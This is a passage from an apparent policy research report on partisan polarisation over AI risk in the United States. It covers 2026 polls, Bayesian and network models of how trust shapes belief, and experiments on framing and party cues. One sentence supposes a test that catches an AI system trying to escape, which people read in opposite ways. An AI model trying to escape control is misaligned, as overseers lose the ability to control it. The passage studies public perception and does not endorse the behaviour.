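Cawley's figures should be treated with caution because they come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute favours stronger safeguards, and an advocacy group can choose questions that suit its position. One of the survey's headline results is that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which is an easy measure to support. But the institute is not the only source of evidence for its broader finding.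 In the Quinnipiac University Poll in September, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

| Question | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
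| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will have a negative effect on jobs | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| AI needs guardrails | Cawley, June 2026 (advocacy poll) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
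| A treaty should ban lethal autonomous weapons | University of Maryland | 77% | 75% | 2 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 |

### Whether the September statement moved opinion

A pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question shortly before and after 14 September, and publish the answers by party, to find out whether Trump's posts widened the partisan gap. The closest available comparison uses Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% of adults expected more harm, compared with 53% in the survey published on 30 September, a difference well within the margin of error.

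However, a national figure can stay stable while the parties move apart. If the share of Republicans expecting more harm had fallen from 52% to 46% and the share of Democrats had risen from 59% to 65%, the gap would have grown from 7 points to 19. The national figure would hardly have changed if the sample had similar numbers of each. The six months between the surveys also included the attack on Hugging Face, the companies' own warnings and most of a midterm campaign, so even a clear change would have had several possible causes.

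Combining results from different pollsters is not a reliable way to fill the gap in the polling, as results on which party would handle AI better show. On 15 September, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. On 29 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% among registered voters. In that order, the three results look like a collapse in Republican standing after the president's posts.

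But in the AP-NORC poll, from the last week of September, neither party had an advantage. AP-NORC separately reported people who trusted neither party (about four in ten) and people who trusted both equally (nearly two in ten). Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job and recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which pushes undecided people to pick a party. Since two polls published within ten days of each other differed this much, a similar difference between an earlier poll and a later one is no evidence that anyone changed their mind.

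Pollsters also differ in whom they interview, how they group independents and how they word questions. Some sample all adults and others only registered or likely voters. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party, while Quinnipiac reports independents separately. Small changes in wording can even remove the gap between the parties. In Annenberg's spring survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. In Quinnipiac's survey, taken at almost the same time, 24% of employed Democrats and 26% of employed Republicans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete.

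The polls do support two more limited conclusions. First, the president's statement did not create the division, because wide gaps existed well before September, including 24 points on regulation in Annenberg's spring survey and 21 points on strong concern in Quinnipiac's. Second, the statement did not immediately turn most Republicans against safety measures. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation. The published results do not include a sponsor's name, so they deserve the same caution as those of an advocacy poll.

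The cue may have had little immediate effect because many of Trump's supporters apparently had no opinion of his AI policy. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were not sure. More of them could form an opinion if he keeps returning to the subject, and a party cue may take months to reach people who pay little attention to politics.

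A modest effect would be hard to detect in any case. Annenberg interviewed 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the summer. By a rough calculation that allows for weighting, the partisan gap on its regulation question has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the change in that gap between two separate samples of this size has a margin of about 10. Trump's posts could have widened the gap by five points, enough to matter in a close vote in Congress, and pollsters could not have distinguished the change from chance.

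### What a panel study would add

A panel study interviews the same people more than once, as Annenberg did with 1,241 people across its two surveys. The main advantage is precision, because comparing each person only with themselves keeps differences between people from blurring the estimate of change. When Annenberg compared the two full samples, the share saying the government had done too little rose by an estimated 2.5 points, with a 95% interval about 9 points wide. Comparing each person's two answers gave an estimated rise of 3.4 points, with an interval about 7 points wide that still just included zero.

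A panel also separates people who change their minds from people who change their party. In a group of 100 Republicans, 50 might think AI is moving too fast. If ten of those 50 start calling themselves independents because the president's posts annoy them, 40 of the remaining 90 Republicans, or 44%, hold that view. An ordinary poll would show a six-point drop in Republican concern, although nobody had changed their opinion of AI. A panel that recorded each person's party in the spring would avoid this mistake.

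Annenberg's clearest result concerns data centres. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, and the comparison of individual answers confirms the shift. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap narrowed slightly, from 18 points to 15. An AI issue can therefore become much more contentious within four months without the parties moving apart. Republicans moved towards a view that Trump later blamed on a conspiracy, in September.

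Opinion on RSI may not follow the same course. People can judge a data centre by its noise or their electricity bills, whatever their party's leaders think of it. They are likely to rely more on party cues about RSI, because they cannot observe how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

Annenberg's second round of interviews ended on 19 July, eight weeks before Trump's posts. Asking the same people the same questions again would show whether those who were Republicans in the spring had become less worried. Asking whether they had heard about the posts would also help, although Republicans who follow the president closely probably already differed from other Republicans. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call to slow down also came within a week of the posts, and many people would have heard about all three together. Repeat interviews could show who changed their views and roughly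 when, but researchers would have to control who heard the president's words to isolate their effect.

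## Formal models of why the same evidence can leave people divided

A panel study could show that Republicans grew less worried about AI after September, but not why. They might have stopped trusting the people who issue the warnings, or disliked what the warnings implied. Formal models help because researchers specify how people reason and then work out what those people would come to believe. Several models show that people who see the same evidence and reason carefully can still move further apart in their beliefs.

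### How trust changes the value of a report

Suppose a source reports that AI has sped up AI research. An honest source makes this report with probability 0.9 if the acceleration claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, because measurements can mislead. A biased source always makes it. For a reader who gives the source a chance t of being honest, the probability of hearing the report is

P(report | claim true) = 0.9t + (1 − t)

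P(report | claim false) = 0.3t + (1 − t)

If the reader starts at 0.5 and thinks the source is 90% likely to be honest, these probabilities are 0.91 and 0.37. Bayes' rule then gives 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.37), or about 0.71. If the reader puts the chance of honesty at 10%, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.93, and belief rises only to 0.52. Distrustful readers expected the report either way, so they learn almost nothing from it. Noor and Yang prove in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) that people who doubt a source but otherwise follow the main principles of Bayesian reasoning must update in this way, as if the report came from a mixture of the stated process and another.

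| Chance that a source is honest | Belief after one report | After reports from four independent sources | After four reports from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Two readers begin equally confident in a claim, but one has 90% trust in the reports about it and the other has 10%. They are 20 points apart after one positive report and 41 points apart after four independent ones, although both have become more confident in the claim. More such reports would eventually close the gap, but the distrustful reader would need about 50 to reach 96% confidence.

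Repeated reports from one company are weaker evidence than the same number from separate groups, because a single bias could explain them all. A long run of positive results can also look suspicious, since an honest source would fail to detect a real speed-up one time in ten. After ten consecutive positive reports from one source, the trusting reader's belief that the speed-up is real falls back to 81%, and their estimate of the source's honesty falls from 90% to 61%.

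In this example a biased source never reports that there has been no speed-up, so if a source does report this, both readers conclude that it is honest and lower their probability to 0.125. Evidence is most persuasive when it goes against what people think the source wants to say. Real motives are harder to read, because a company might exaggerate a speed-up to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation.

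Startling results also persuade people less when they don't fully trust the source. Suppose honest sources make a more dramatic report a tenth as often, with probability 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.03 if it is false. The ratio is still three to one, so a reader with complete trust would reach a probability of 0.75 after either report. A reader with 90% trust reaches only 0.59 after the dramatic one, because bias is now the more likely explanation for it. Noor and Yang cite an experiment in which people responded less to rarer signals.

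### When trust falls after the evidence arrives

These figures seem to favour early testing. Suppose four independent groups report a speed-up while nearly everyone trusts them, and belief in the speed-up reaches 0.97 among supporters of both parties. One party's leader then calls the groups dishonest, and that party's supporters cut their trust in the groups to 10%. If they apply this distrust only to later reports, their belief stays at 0.97. If the accusation had come first, the same four reports would have raised their belief only to 0.56.

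However, supporters who think it through will distrust the old reports too. Unless the groups became biased only recently, their spring reports deserve no more trust than their autumn ones. If these supporters recalculate from 0.5 with 10% trust, they reach 0.56, where they would have been if the accusation had come first. The other party's supporters remain at 0.97, so early testing has delayed the 41-point gap but not reduced it.

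This reversal does not depend on the particular numbers. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that the order in which a Bayesian receives information should not affect the final belief. For people who reason this way, an early test can have a lasting effect by adding to the evidence or changing what politicians do, but not merely by coming first.

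Careful reasoners would also question the accusation. Their trust in the source should fall only to the extent that the accusation is more likely when the source is biased, so an accusation from a leader who calls every inconvenient source dishonest should not lower it. If trust fell to 50%, four independent reports would still raise the belief of the leader's supporters to 0.82, compared with 0.59 after a single report. Starting early helps by giving several groups time to produce independent reports and build a record of predictions that people can check.

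Real people may also remember a conclusion after forgetting where it came from, which would make both early evidence and early misinformation last. In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng argue that people depart from strict Bayesian reasoning in another way, by overestimating how much they can learn when they are unsure of both the facts and the expert's credibility. In their model, first impressions of credibility cause lasting disagreement, and too little trust is hard to correct. Timing would then matter, but early evidence would not always help. Most of the public first heard figures on recursive self-improvement (RSI) from Anthropic, which was reporting on itself.

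### How honest researchers can split into camps

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) makes trust depend on how much people disagree. In the earlier examples, trust was either assumed or changed by an accusation. The paper's motivating case is chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and prescribe long ones, while most think the lasting symptoms have other causes. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's research.

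In the model, researchers choose repeatedly between two actions, such as medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is in fact slightly better, but the researchers know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, those at 0.5 or above try B a fixed number of times, and the rest use A, from which they learn nothing new. All the researchers then see all the results and update their beliefs. If they trust each other fully, they always end in agreement, usually on B. Sometimes a run of bad luck persuades them all to give up B, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake.

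O'Connor and Weatherall then add distrust. When Ian tells Jill about some evidence E, she gives it this probability of being real:

P_new(E) = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P_old(E))

Here d is the distance between their beliefs, m is how quickly trust falls with distance, and P_old(E) is how likely Jill thought such a result was before Ian reported it. She works out what she would believe if the evidence were real and what she would believe if it were not, then averages the two, giving the first a weight of P_new(E) and the second a weight of 1 − P_new(E). If she and Ian agree exactly, she accepts his evidence in full. Once m × d reaches 1, P_new(E) equals P_old(E) and his report does not change her beliefs.

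If m = 2, influence stops at a distance of 0.5. Ian starts with a credence of 0.6 that B is better, and Jill starts with 0.2. Both know that B works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Ian tries it ten times and succeeds seven times, which moves him to 0.88. If Jill fully trusted his report, she would move to 0.56 and start testing B herself, but because she is 0.4 away from Ian, she moves only to 0.27. His result has widened the distance between them to 0.61, so Jill ignores his next report, even though he is honest and right and she moved in the right direction.

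O'Connor and Weatherall ran a thousand simulations for each combination of settings, with groups of 2 to 20 researchers. Overall, 50% of the simulations ended with the group split into stable camps, 40% with agreement on the better treatment and 10% with agreement on the worse one. They caution against reading much into these percentages, which depend on the settings. They also count a group as divided even if only one person disagrees with the rest.

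Stable camps formed only when m was above 1, meaning that researchers who disagreed enough stopped influencing each other entirely. When m was exactly 1, every group eventually agreed but took two or three times as long as with full trust. A clearer advantage for B made division less likely, but had little effect when trust fell steeply with distance between beliefs. In another version, researchers treat evidence from someone they strongly distrust as a reason to believe the opposite. Both camps then move towards near-certainty, and more researchers usually end up wrong.

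This model gives the best formal support for the claim that early evidence can prevent polarisation. Results that arrive while people's beliefs are close can keep them close, whereas later results may influence only those who already nearly agree. Order matters because the model's researchers, unlike the party supporters in the earlier example, never reweigh reports they have accepted. But the effect depends on how close beliefs are when the results arrive, and people can be far apart even on a question that is new to the public. In the simulations, camps often formed from random starting beliefs.

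O'Connor and Weatherall suggest having a neutral group review the evidence on Lyme disease, since doctors may trust people whose views are closer to their own. In their example, a researcher with a credence of 0.5 would differ from Jill by only 0.23 and could still influence her. Telling everyone to trust all evidence equally would be risky because some sources mislead. In 1954, for instance, tobacco companies created a research committee that spread misleading results. Doubting sources whose results keep differing from most other people's would be safer, but harder to do.

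### How the same result can move people in opposite directions

Reasonable people can also diverge for reasons other than distrust. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. They agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, but disagree about who is playing white.

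Jern and colleagues work out when the same result can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the two agree on how the result depends on whether the claim is true, this can happen only if the result also depends on something else they disagree about.

Jern and colleagues apply a formal model to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed, which many psychologists took as proof of irrationality. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the penalty deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters crime and an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that a study finds the truth 90% of the time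 if the expert consensus is right, but only 50% of the time if the consensus is wrong, because researchers are biased towards it. After reading one study on each side, Alice should move from 80% to 88% and Bob from 20% to 12%, because each has a reason to blame the opposing study on bias. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results cannot rule out such reasoning, not that the participants used it.

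Another of their cases is a 1991 study by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and both became surer of their views. Someone who expects breakdowns and trusts the safeguards sees a system that worked, while someone who thinks a safe plant would have no breakdowns sees a disaster narrowly avoided. People could interpret a test that catches an AI system trying to escape in the same two ways. In the 2023 forecasting study, even people worried about AI interpreted such a discovery differently.

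Jern and colleagues also asked 417 people to diagnose a fictional patient from two contradictory tests. Some had background information that made it correct to become more confident. Among participants reminded that the two tests could not both be right, 43% of those with this information became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response among people with this information was to become less confident. Judgements therefore shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but many people did not follow it.

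Evidence that two issues are linked can push people further apart on both. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) illustrates this with economic and immigration policy, but the example applies equally well to two warnings. Suppose one person thinks each warning is 62.5% likely to be right, and another thinks each is 37.5% likely. They then learn that the warnings are either both right or both wrong, but not which. The first person moves to 75% on each and the second to 25%, so the gap between them doubles from 25 percentage points to 50. President Trump's comparison of AI warnings with climate change could have this effect on people who accept it, even though it includes no evidence about AI.

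These results are a reason to prefer tests whose meaning does not depend on another disputed question. A doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress is fairly direct evidence of acceleration, but it is less direct evidence on the feedback claim, because its relevance there depends on disputed views about hiring, computing power and diminishing returns. *Change My View?* (2026) describes related models by Freeborn, in which more shared evidence can entrench a disagreement between rational people. One possible remedy is for them to agree first on the background assumptions that determine how they weigh the evidence.

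### Telling distrust from motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is a simpler explanation, but it predicts much of the same behaviour as Bayesian updating. A Republican who dismisses a report on climate change may want to protect a belief, or may sincerely doubt the scientists. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence on climate opinion fits both accounts. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, in a standard model, for anyone who reasons from motives, there is a fully Bayesian reasoner with different priors who would hold identical beliefs after any signal. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to METR's report therefore could not by itself show which account is right.

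If people are divided because some distrust the source, a more credible source should help. But people who are motivated to reject the evidence may find fault with any source, and it might work better to change what accepting the evidence seems to require of them.

Researchers can separate the two accounts with more specialised tests, such as varying the order of information. A motive can distort how people read the evidence only if they learn which side they are on before reading it. A Bayesian would end up with the same belief in either order. Little and Nunnari found no order effect for party endorsements, but they did find one when people had to argue for a position.

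Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, devised a test to separate motivated reasoning from distrust of a source. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to have sped up Anthropic's progress by more or less than 1.5 times. They then receive a message that the true figure is higher, either from an accurate source or from one that always states the opposite of the truth. Because the person considered higher and lower equally likely, both sources were equally likely to send this message, so a Bayesian would learn nothing about which one did. If people find the message more believable when they like it, motivated reasoning is a better explanation. Thaler found this pattern on several political topics, including climate change.

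It would also help to ask people in advance how they expect to react. The trusting reader in the first example had a 64% chance of hearing about a speed-up and moving to 0.71, and a 36% chance of hearing that there was none and dropping to 0.125. The average, weighted by those chances, is exactly the 0.5 the reader started with. A standard Bayesian's expected future belief always equals their current one, so anyone who knows beforehand that a test will strengthen their view whatever it finds is not reasoning in the standard Bayesian way. Dorst uses this point in *Rational Polarization* against explanations based on trust or background beliefs, including those of O'Connor and Weatherall and of Jern and colleagues. People can often predict which way they will move, and standard Bayesian models count that as irrational. Dorst thinks it can be rational, but only if some of the standard assumptions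 are dropped. O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that their trust rule is reasonable, not that it is fully rational.

The two explanations can both be true. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows how a small bias can grow into a large difference in trust. People in the model judge a source by how often it agrees with their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. Suppose a person's judgement has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. Even a perfect source would then have a correlation of only 0.1 with that judgement. If a worthless source has a correlation of 0.05 with it because they share a political slant, the person will think the source is half as accurate as a perfect one.

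This is likely to happen with RSI, which few people can judge from experience. Seeing a range of sources may not help either. Gentzkow and colleagues find that people who do can end up as divided as those who see only their own side's sources.

### What the models assume about early evidence

In all the models, early evidence works best when people trust its source and hold similar views, but the models simplify both conditions. In the worked example, readers know exactly how often an honest source makes mistakes, and a source is either honest or always biased. A real laboratory may measure carefully and still choose which results to publish. Redactions like those in METR's assessment also prevent readers from checking the error rate.

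In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, trust depends only on how far apart two people's views are on the question at hand. Voters also judge sources by party and past disputes, so they may trust some sources more than others before they have any view on RSI. The researchers in the model also all see one another's results, whereas most voters would hear about a test through a headline or a politician.

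None of these models includes a leader who decides whether to attack a source. The worked example takes the leader's accusation as given. A real leader would consider whether it was likely to succeed, and might keep quiet if supporters had already seen the source's predictions come true. The claim that early evidence can prevent polarisation depends on leaders making that calculation.

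## Experiments on how framing and party cues change the effect of evidence

Experimenters can randomly assign who reads a piece of evidence and who also hears a politician dispute it. This lets them separate two effects that polls mix together. A leader may move supporters directly towards a position, and may also make them less responsive to evidence against it. As far as voters are concerned, only the second effect is a strong reason to publish evidence before leaders speak, because without it the evidence would persuade people just as well afterwards.

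### Balanced information that divided its readers

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2009) studied a technology that most people had not yet thought about. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials on a scale of billionths of a metre. Polls had found that few Americans knew much about it, but that those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some researchers inferred that support would grow as information spread. In a working paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, the team contrasted this prediction with another, that balanced information would divide people by cultural outlook.

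In this research, an outlook combines a person's views on individual freedom and social hierarchy. People with individualist values tend to doubt warnings about technology, because accepting them would justify restricting commerce, which they admire. People with egalitarian values tend to blame commerce for inequality, so they find it easier to believe that industry is dangerous.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports a survey of 1,862 Americans, some of whom were given balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits. About 80% had heard little or nothing about the subject, yet 90% had an opinion from the outset on whether the risks outweighed the benefits. Compared with people who were not given this information, individualist and hierarchical readers were more likely to see mainly benefits, and egalitarian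 and communitarian readers were more likely to see mainly risks. In polls, people who already knew about nanotechnology tended to approve of it, but they also tended to be individualist and hierarchical, so their values may have produced both their interest and their approval.

This counts against the early-evidence claim because the readers divided without any politician prompting them. The experiment is a limited guide to recursive self-improvement (RSI), however. The researchers could not assign outlooks at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain the division. Readers also received a list of considerations on both sides and had to decide how much each one mattered. A single measurement leaves less room for such judgement, though METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic still leaves a good deal.

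In a second experiment, the researchers attributed the arguments to fictional policy experts. People tended to adopt the view of whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. But when people saw experts with values like their own on both sides of the debate, those with different outlooks moved closer together. Kahan and Rejeski argue that people could no longer use an expert's values as a shortcut and had to attend to the arguments. The finding suggests that a dispute about RSI with conservatives and liberals on both sides might divide the public less than one in which all the worried experts seem to come from the same political camp.

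The third experiment varied which uses of nanotechnology people had in mind when they read the balanced information. Mentioning consumer goods made individualists see greater benefits and egalitarians greater risks, and mentioning pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. A frame meant to appeal to everyone, in which companies made money by cleaning up the environment, failed to bring the groups together. Describing nanotechnology as a defence against arsenic in groundwater or biological attack made people more afraid of it, apparently because their anxiety about those threats spread to the technology. Kahan and Rejeski concluded that framing effects were still largely unpredictable, and wanted field experiments with real scientists and real data.

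### Facts, frames and talk of politics

Druckman and Bolsen (2011), in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*, tested whether facts carry more weight than frames. They compared arguments that cited scientific findings with arguments that did not, on the topics of carbon nanotubes (microscopic cylinders of carbon) and genetically modified food. Citing findings added little to an argument's power, and factual information in general mattered no more than background factors such as people's values. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they judged new facts by whether those facts fit it.

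This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a measured speed-up will persuade voters better than a slogan. The last result is still a reason to act early, since people are most open to facts before they have made up their minds. But a slogan heard early has the same advantage, so the experiment supports reaching voters first, whether or not the message includes evidence.

In *How Frames Can Undermine Support for Scientific Adaptations*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) found that favourable evidence about nuclear energy lost its effect when people also read that politics had influenced the science, even without being shown that the evidence itself was wrong.

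For RSI, this means that news coverage of the quarrel could weaken the effect of the evidence even if every sentence were true. It is less clear which side would gain. The nuclear experiment suggests that people who no longer know whom to believe favour the status quo. With AI, that could mean leaving companies alone or refusing to let them change society any faster.

### When a party's leader disagrees with the evidence

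Party cues can move opinion a good deal. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* reviews several experiments, including one by Hill and Huber in which people learned how each party had voted in Congress and shifted their positions towards those of their party's politicians. The effect depends on which politicians are on each side. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook asked people about an energy law and varied what they heard about its support. An explicit request to form an accurate opinion changed how much people reasoned from party loyalty. So did support that crossed party lines, unless it amounted to a consensus of both parties.

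That result resembles the one from the nanotechnology experiment with experts on both sides. In each case, party or cultural identity became a poor guide to the right answer. If the same holds for AI, Republican voters might be more likely to look at METR's figures when a few Republican senators publicly accept them and others dispute them than when both parties' leaders issue a joint statement. The experiment was about an energy law, though, and people may respond differently to a warning of catastrophe.

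These studies leave open whether a cue stops evidence from persuading people. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this directly with 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. They collected about 22,500 responses from 4,531 Americans. Some participants read a message, some learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, and some received both. The leader's position influenced participants, often more than the message did, but the message was about as persuasive when they knew their leader disagreed. Rand's explanation, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, is that people treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them.

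Detecting whether a cue interferes with evidence requires a large experiment. If about half of Republicans favour a policy, researchers need roughly 3,100 Republicans for an 80% chance of detecting that a test result changes their support by five percentage points. They need about 12,500 for the same chance of detecting that a cue makes this effect five points smaller, because they must compare four groups instead of two. A small experiment that finds no interference is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Tappin and colleagues reduced this problem by asking each person about several issues.

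Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the original responses and found that the results held up under several further checks. This rules out many errors of analysis but does not show that new participants would behave the same way.

The result partly supports the early-evidence claim, since evidence about AI could still persuade Republicans after the president has called the danger a hoax. But the evidence might not narrow the partisan gap. In an invented example, half of each party's supporters want to slow AI development. A test result raises this share by 6 points in both parties, while the leaders' cues raise it by 8 points among Democrats and lower it by 8 among Republicans. Support is then 64% among Democrats and 48% among Republicans, and the 16-point gap is the same as it would be with the cues alone.

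| What people hear | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The test result | 56% | 56% | 0 |
| Their leaders' opposing cues | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| Both, and the result persuades everyone as before | 64% | 48% | 16 |
| Both, and the result persuades Republicans 28% less | 64% | 46% | 18 |
| Both, and Republicans ignore the result | 64% | 42% | 22 |

If people respond as they did in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, the test result raises support in both parties and leaves the gap at 16 points. The order makes no difference, because adding 6 and subtracting 8 in either order gives the same total. Early evidence would then reduce polarisation only if it persuaded the leaders to send different cues, and none of these experiments studied leaders.

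### Disagreeing with the evidence and attacking its source

The 28% in the table comes from an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a misconception about economic policy and discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. Some had first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. The conversation changed their minds 28% less than it changed the minds of participants who had read a neutral message. In the transcripts, the warned participants argued back more and were less receptive.

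In this experiment a chatbot tried to persuade people about economics, so it did not test opinion about AI risk. It does help explain why Tappin and colleagues found no interference while the 2014 study of nuclear energy did. Tappin's participants learned that a leader held the opposite view, which gave them no reason to doubt the facts in a message, as being told that the source is biased or that politics has influenced the science would. Tappin and colleagues also acknowledge that they presented the leaders' positions without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply. In his September posts, President Trump went beyond stating a position and accused the people issuing the warnings of taking part in a conspiracy.

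Even so, the evidence still had most of its effect on the warned participants. In the previous section's example, one report moved a reader with 90% trust in its source from 0.5 to 0.71. A movement 28% smaller would take the reader to 0.65, the same as if their trust were about 72%. That is far above the 10% at which reports became nearly worthless. However, participants in this experiment read the accusation only once, and a real campaign would repeat it for months.

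DiGiuseppe and Robison gave the warning before the conversation, so their result shows that an attack on a source weakens the effect of what people hear next. It does not show whether people who were already persuaded would change back if the attack came later, and the claim that early evidence can prevent polarisation depends on that. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same evidence and the same accusation in random order, then asking for their opinions again some weeks later.

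The nanotechnology experiment also looks less contradictory beside the one by Tappin and colleagues when we compare what people read. Tappin and colleagues used persuasive messages, which each supported one side and moved people towards it. The information on nanotechnology covered both risks and benefits, so readers could move in opposite directions by giving more weight to different parts of it. METR's findings are closer to the nanotechnology text, since some suggest rapid acceleration and others suggest its limits. A politician who quoted only one half would be sending a one-sided message like those Tappin and colleagues tested. Reporting all the findings may therefore allow more division than advocacy does.

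### Rival frames applied to AI

The largest experiment on political messages about AI suggests that such messages do not divide people. In the preregistered study *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and others read none. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

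Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

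Demand for intervention differed by about 9 points between people who read the optimistic statement and people who read the pessimistic one. If one party's supporters heard only the optimistic statement and the other's heard only the pessimistic one, framing alone could produce a gap of that size. But the statements mostly moved people who had believed the opposite. The optimistic one lowered demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since people who already mention job losses cannot start. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the nanotechnology result, in which information pushed people further in the direction of their values.

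Battiston and colleagues also report that the statements reduced polarisation, meaning that among people willing to sign a petition, fewer chose the optimistic or pessimistic one and more chose the balanced one. This measure differs from the partisan gap, but they also found no significant difference in the statements' effects by political ideology. Polarisation rose in some groups, including people over 65 and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

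The researchers conclude that parties have little to gain from extreme positions on AI and that politicians have been right to hesitate. Since then, candidates of both American parties campaigned on AI in 2026 and the president took a side, which weakens that conclusion. The experiment was also about jobs, and each person heard from a single politician whom nobody contradicted. It shows that a frame need not divide people when the parties are not fighting over it, which is roughly the situation that early evidence is meant to preserve. The experiment did not test what happens when the two parties adopt opposite frames and repeat them for a year.

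The framing of AI's environmental effects can also change support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about these effects. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Who delivered the message made little difference, whereas the expert's perceived values had mattered a great deal in the nanotechnology research. The messenger may matter less when people do not yet associate one side of an issue with people unlike themselves.

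*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People were also much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

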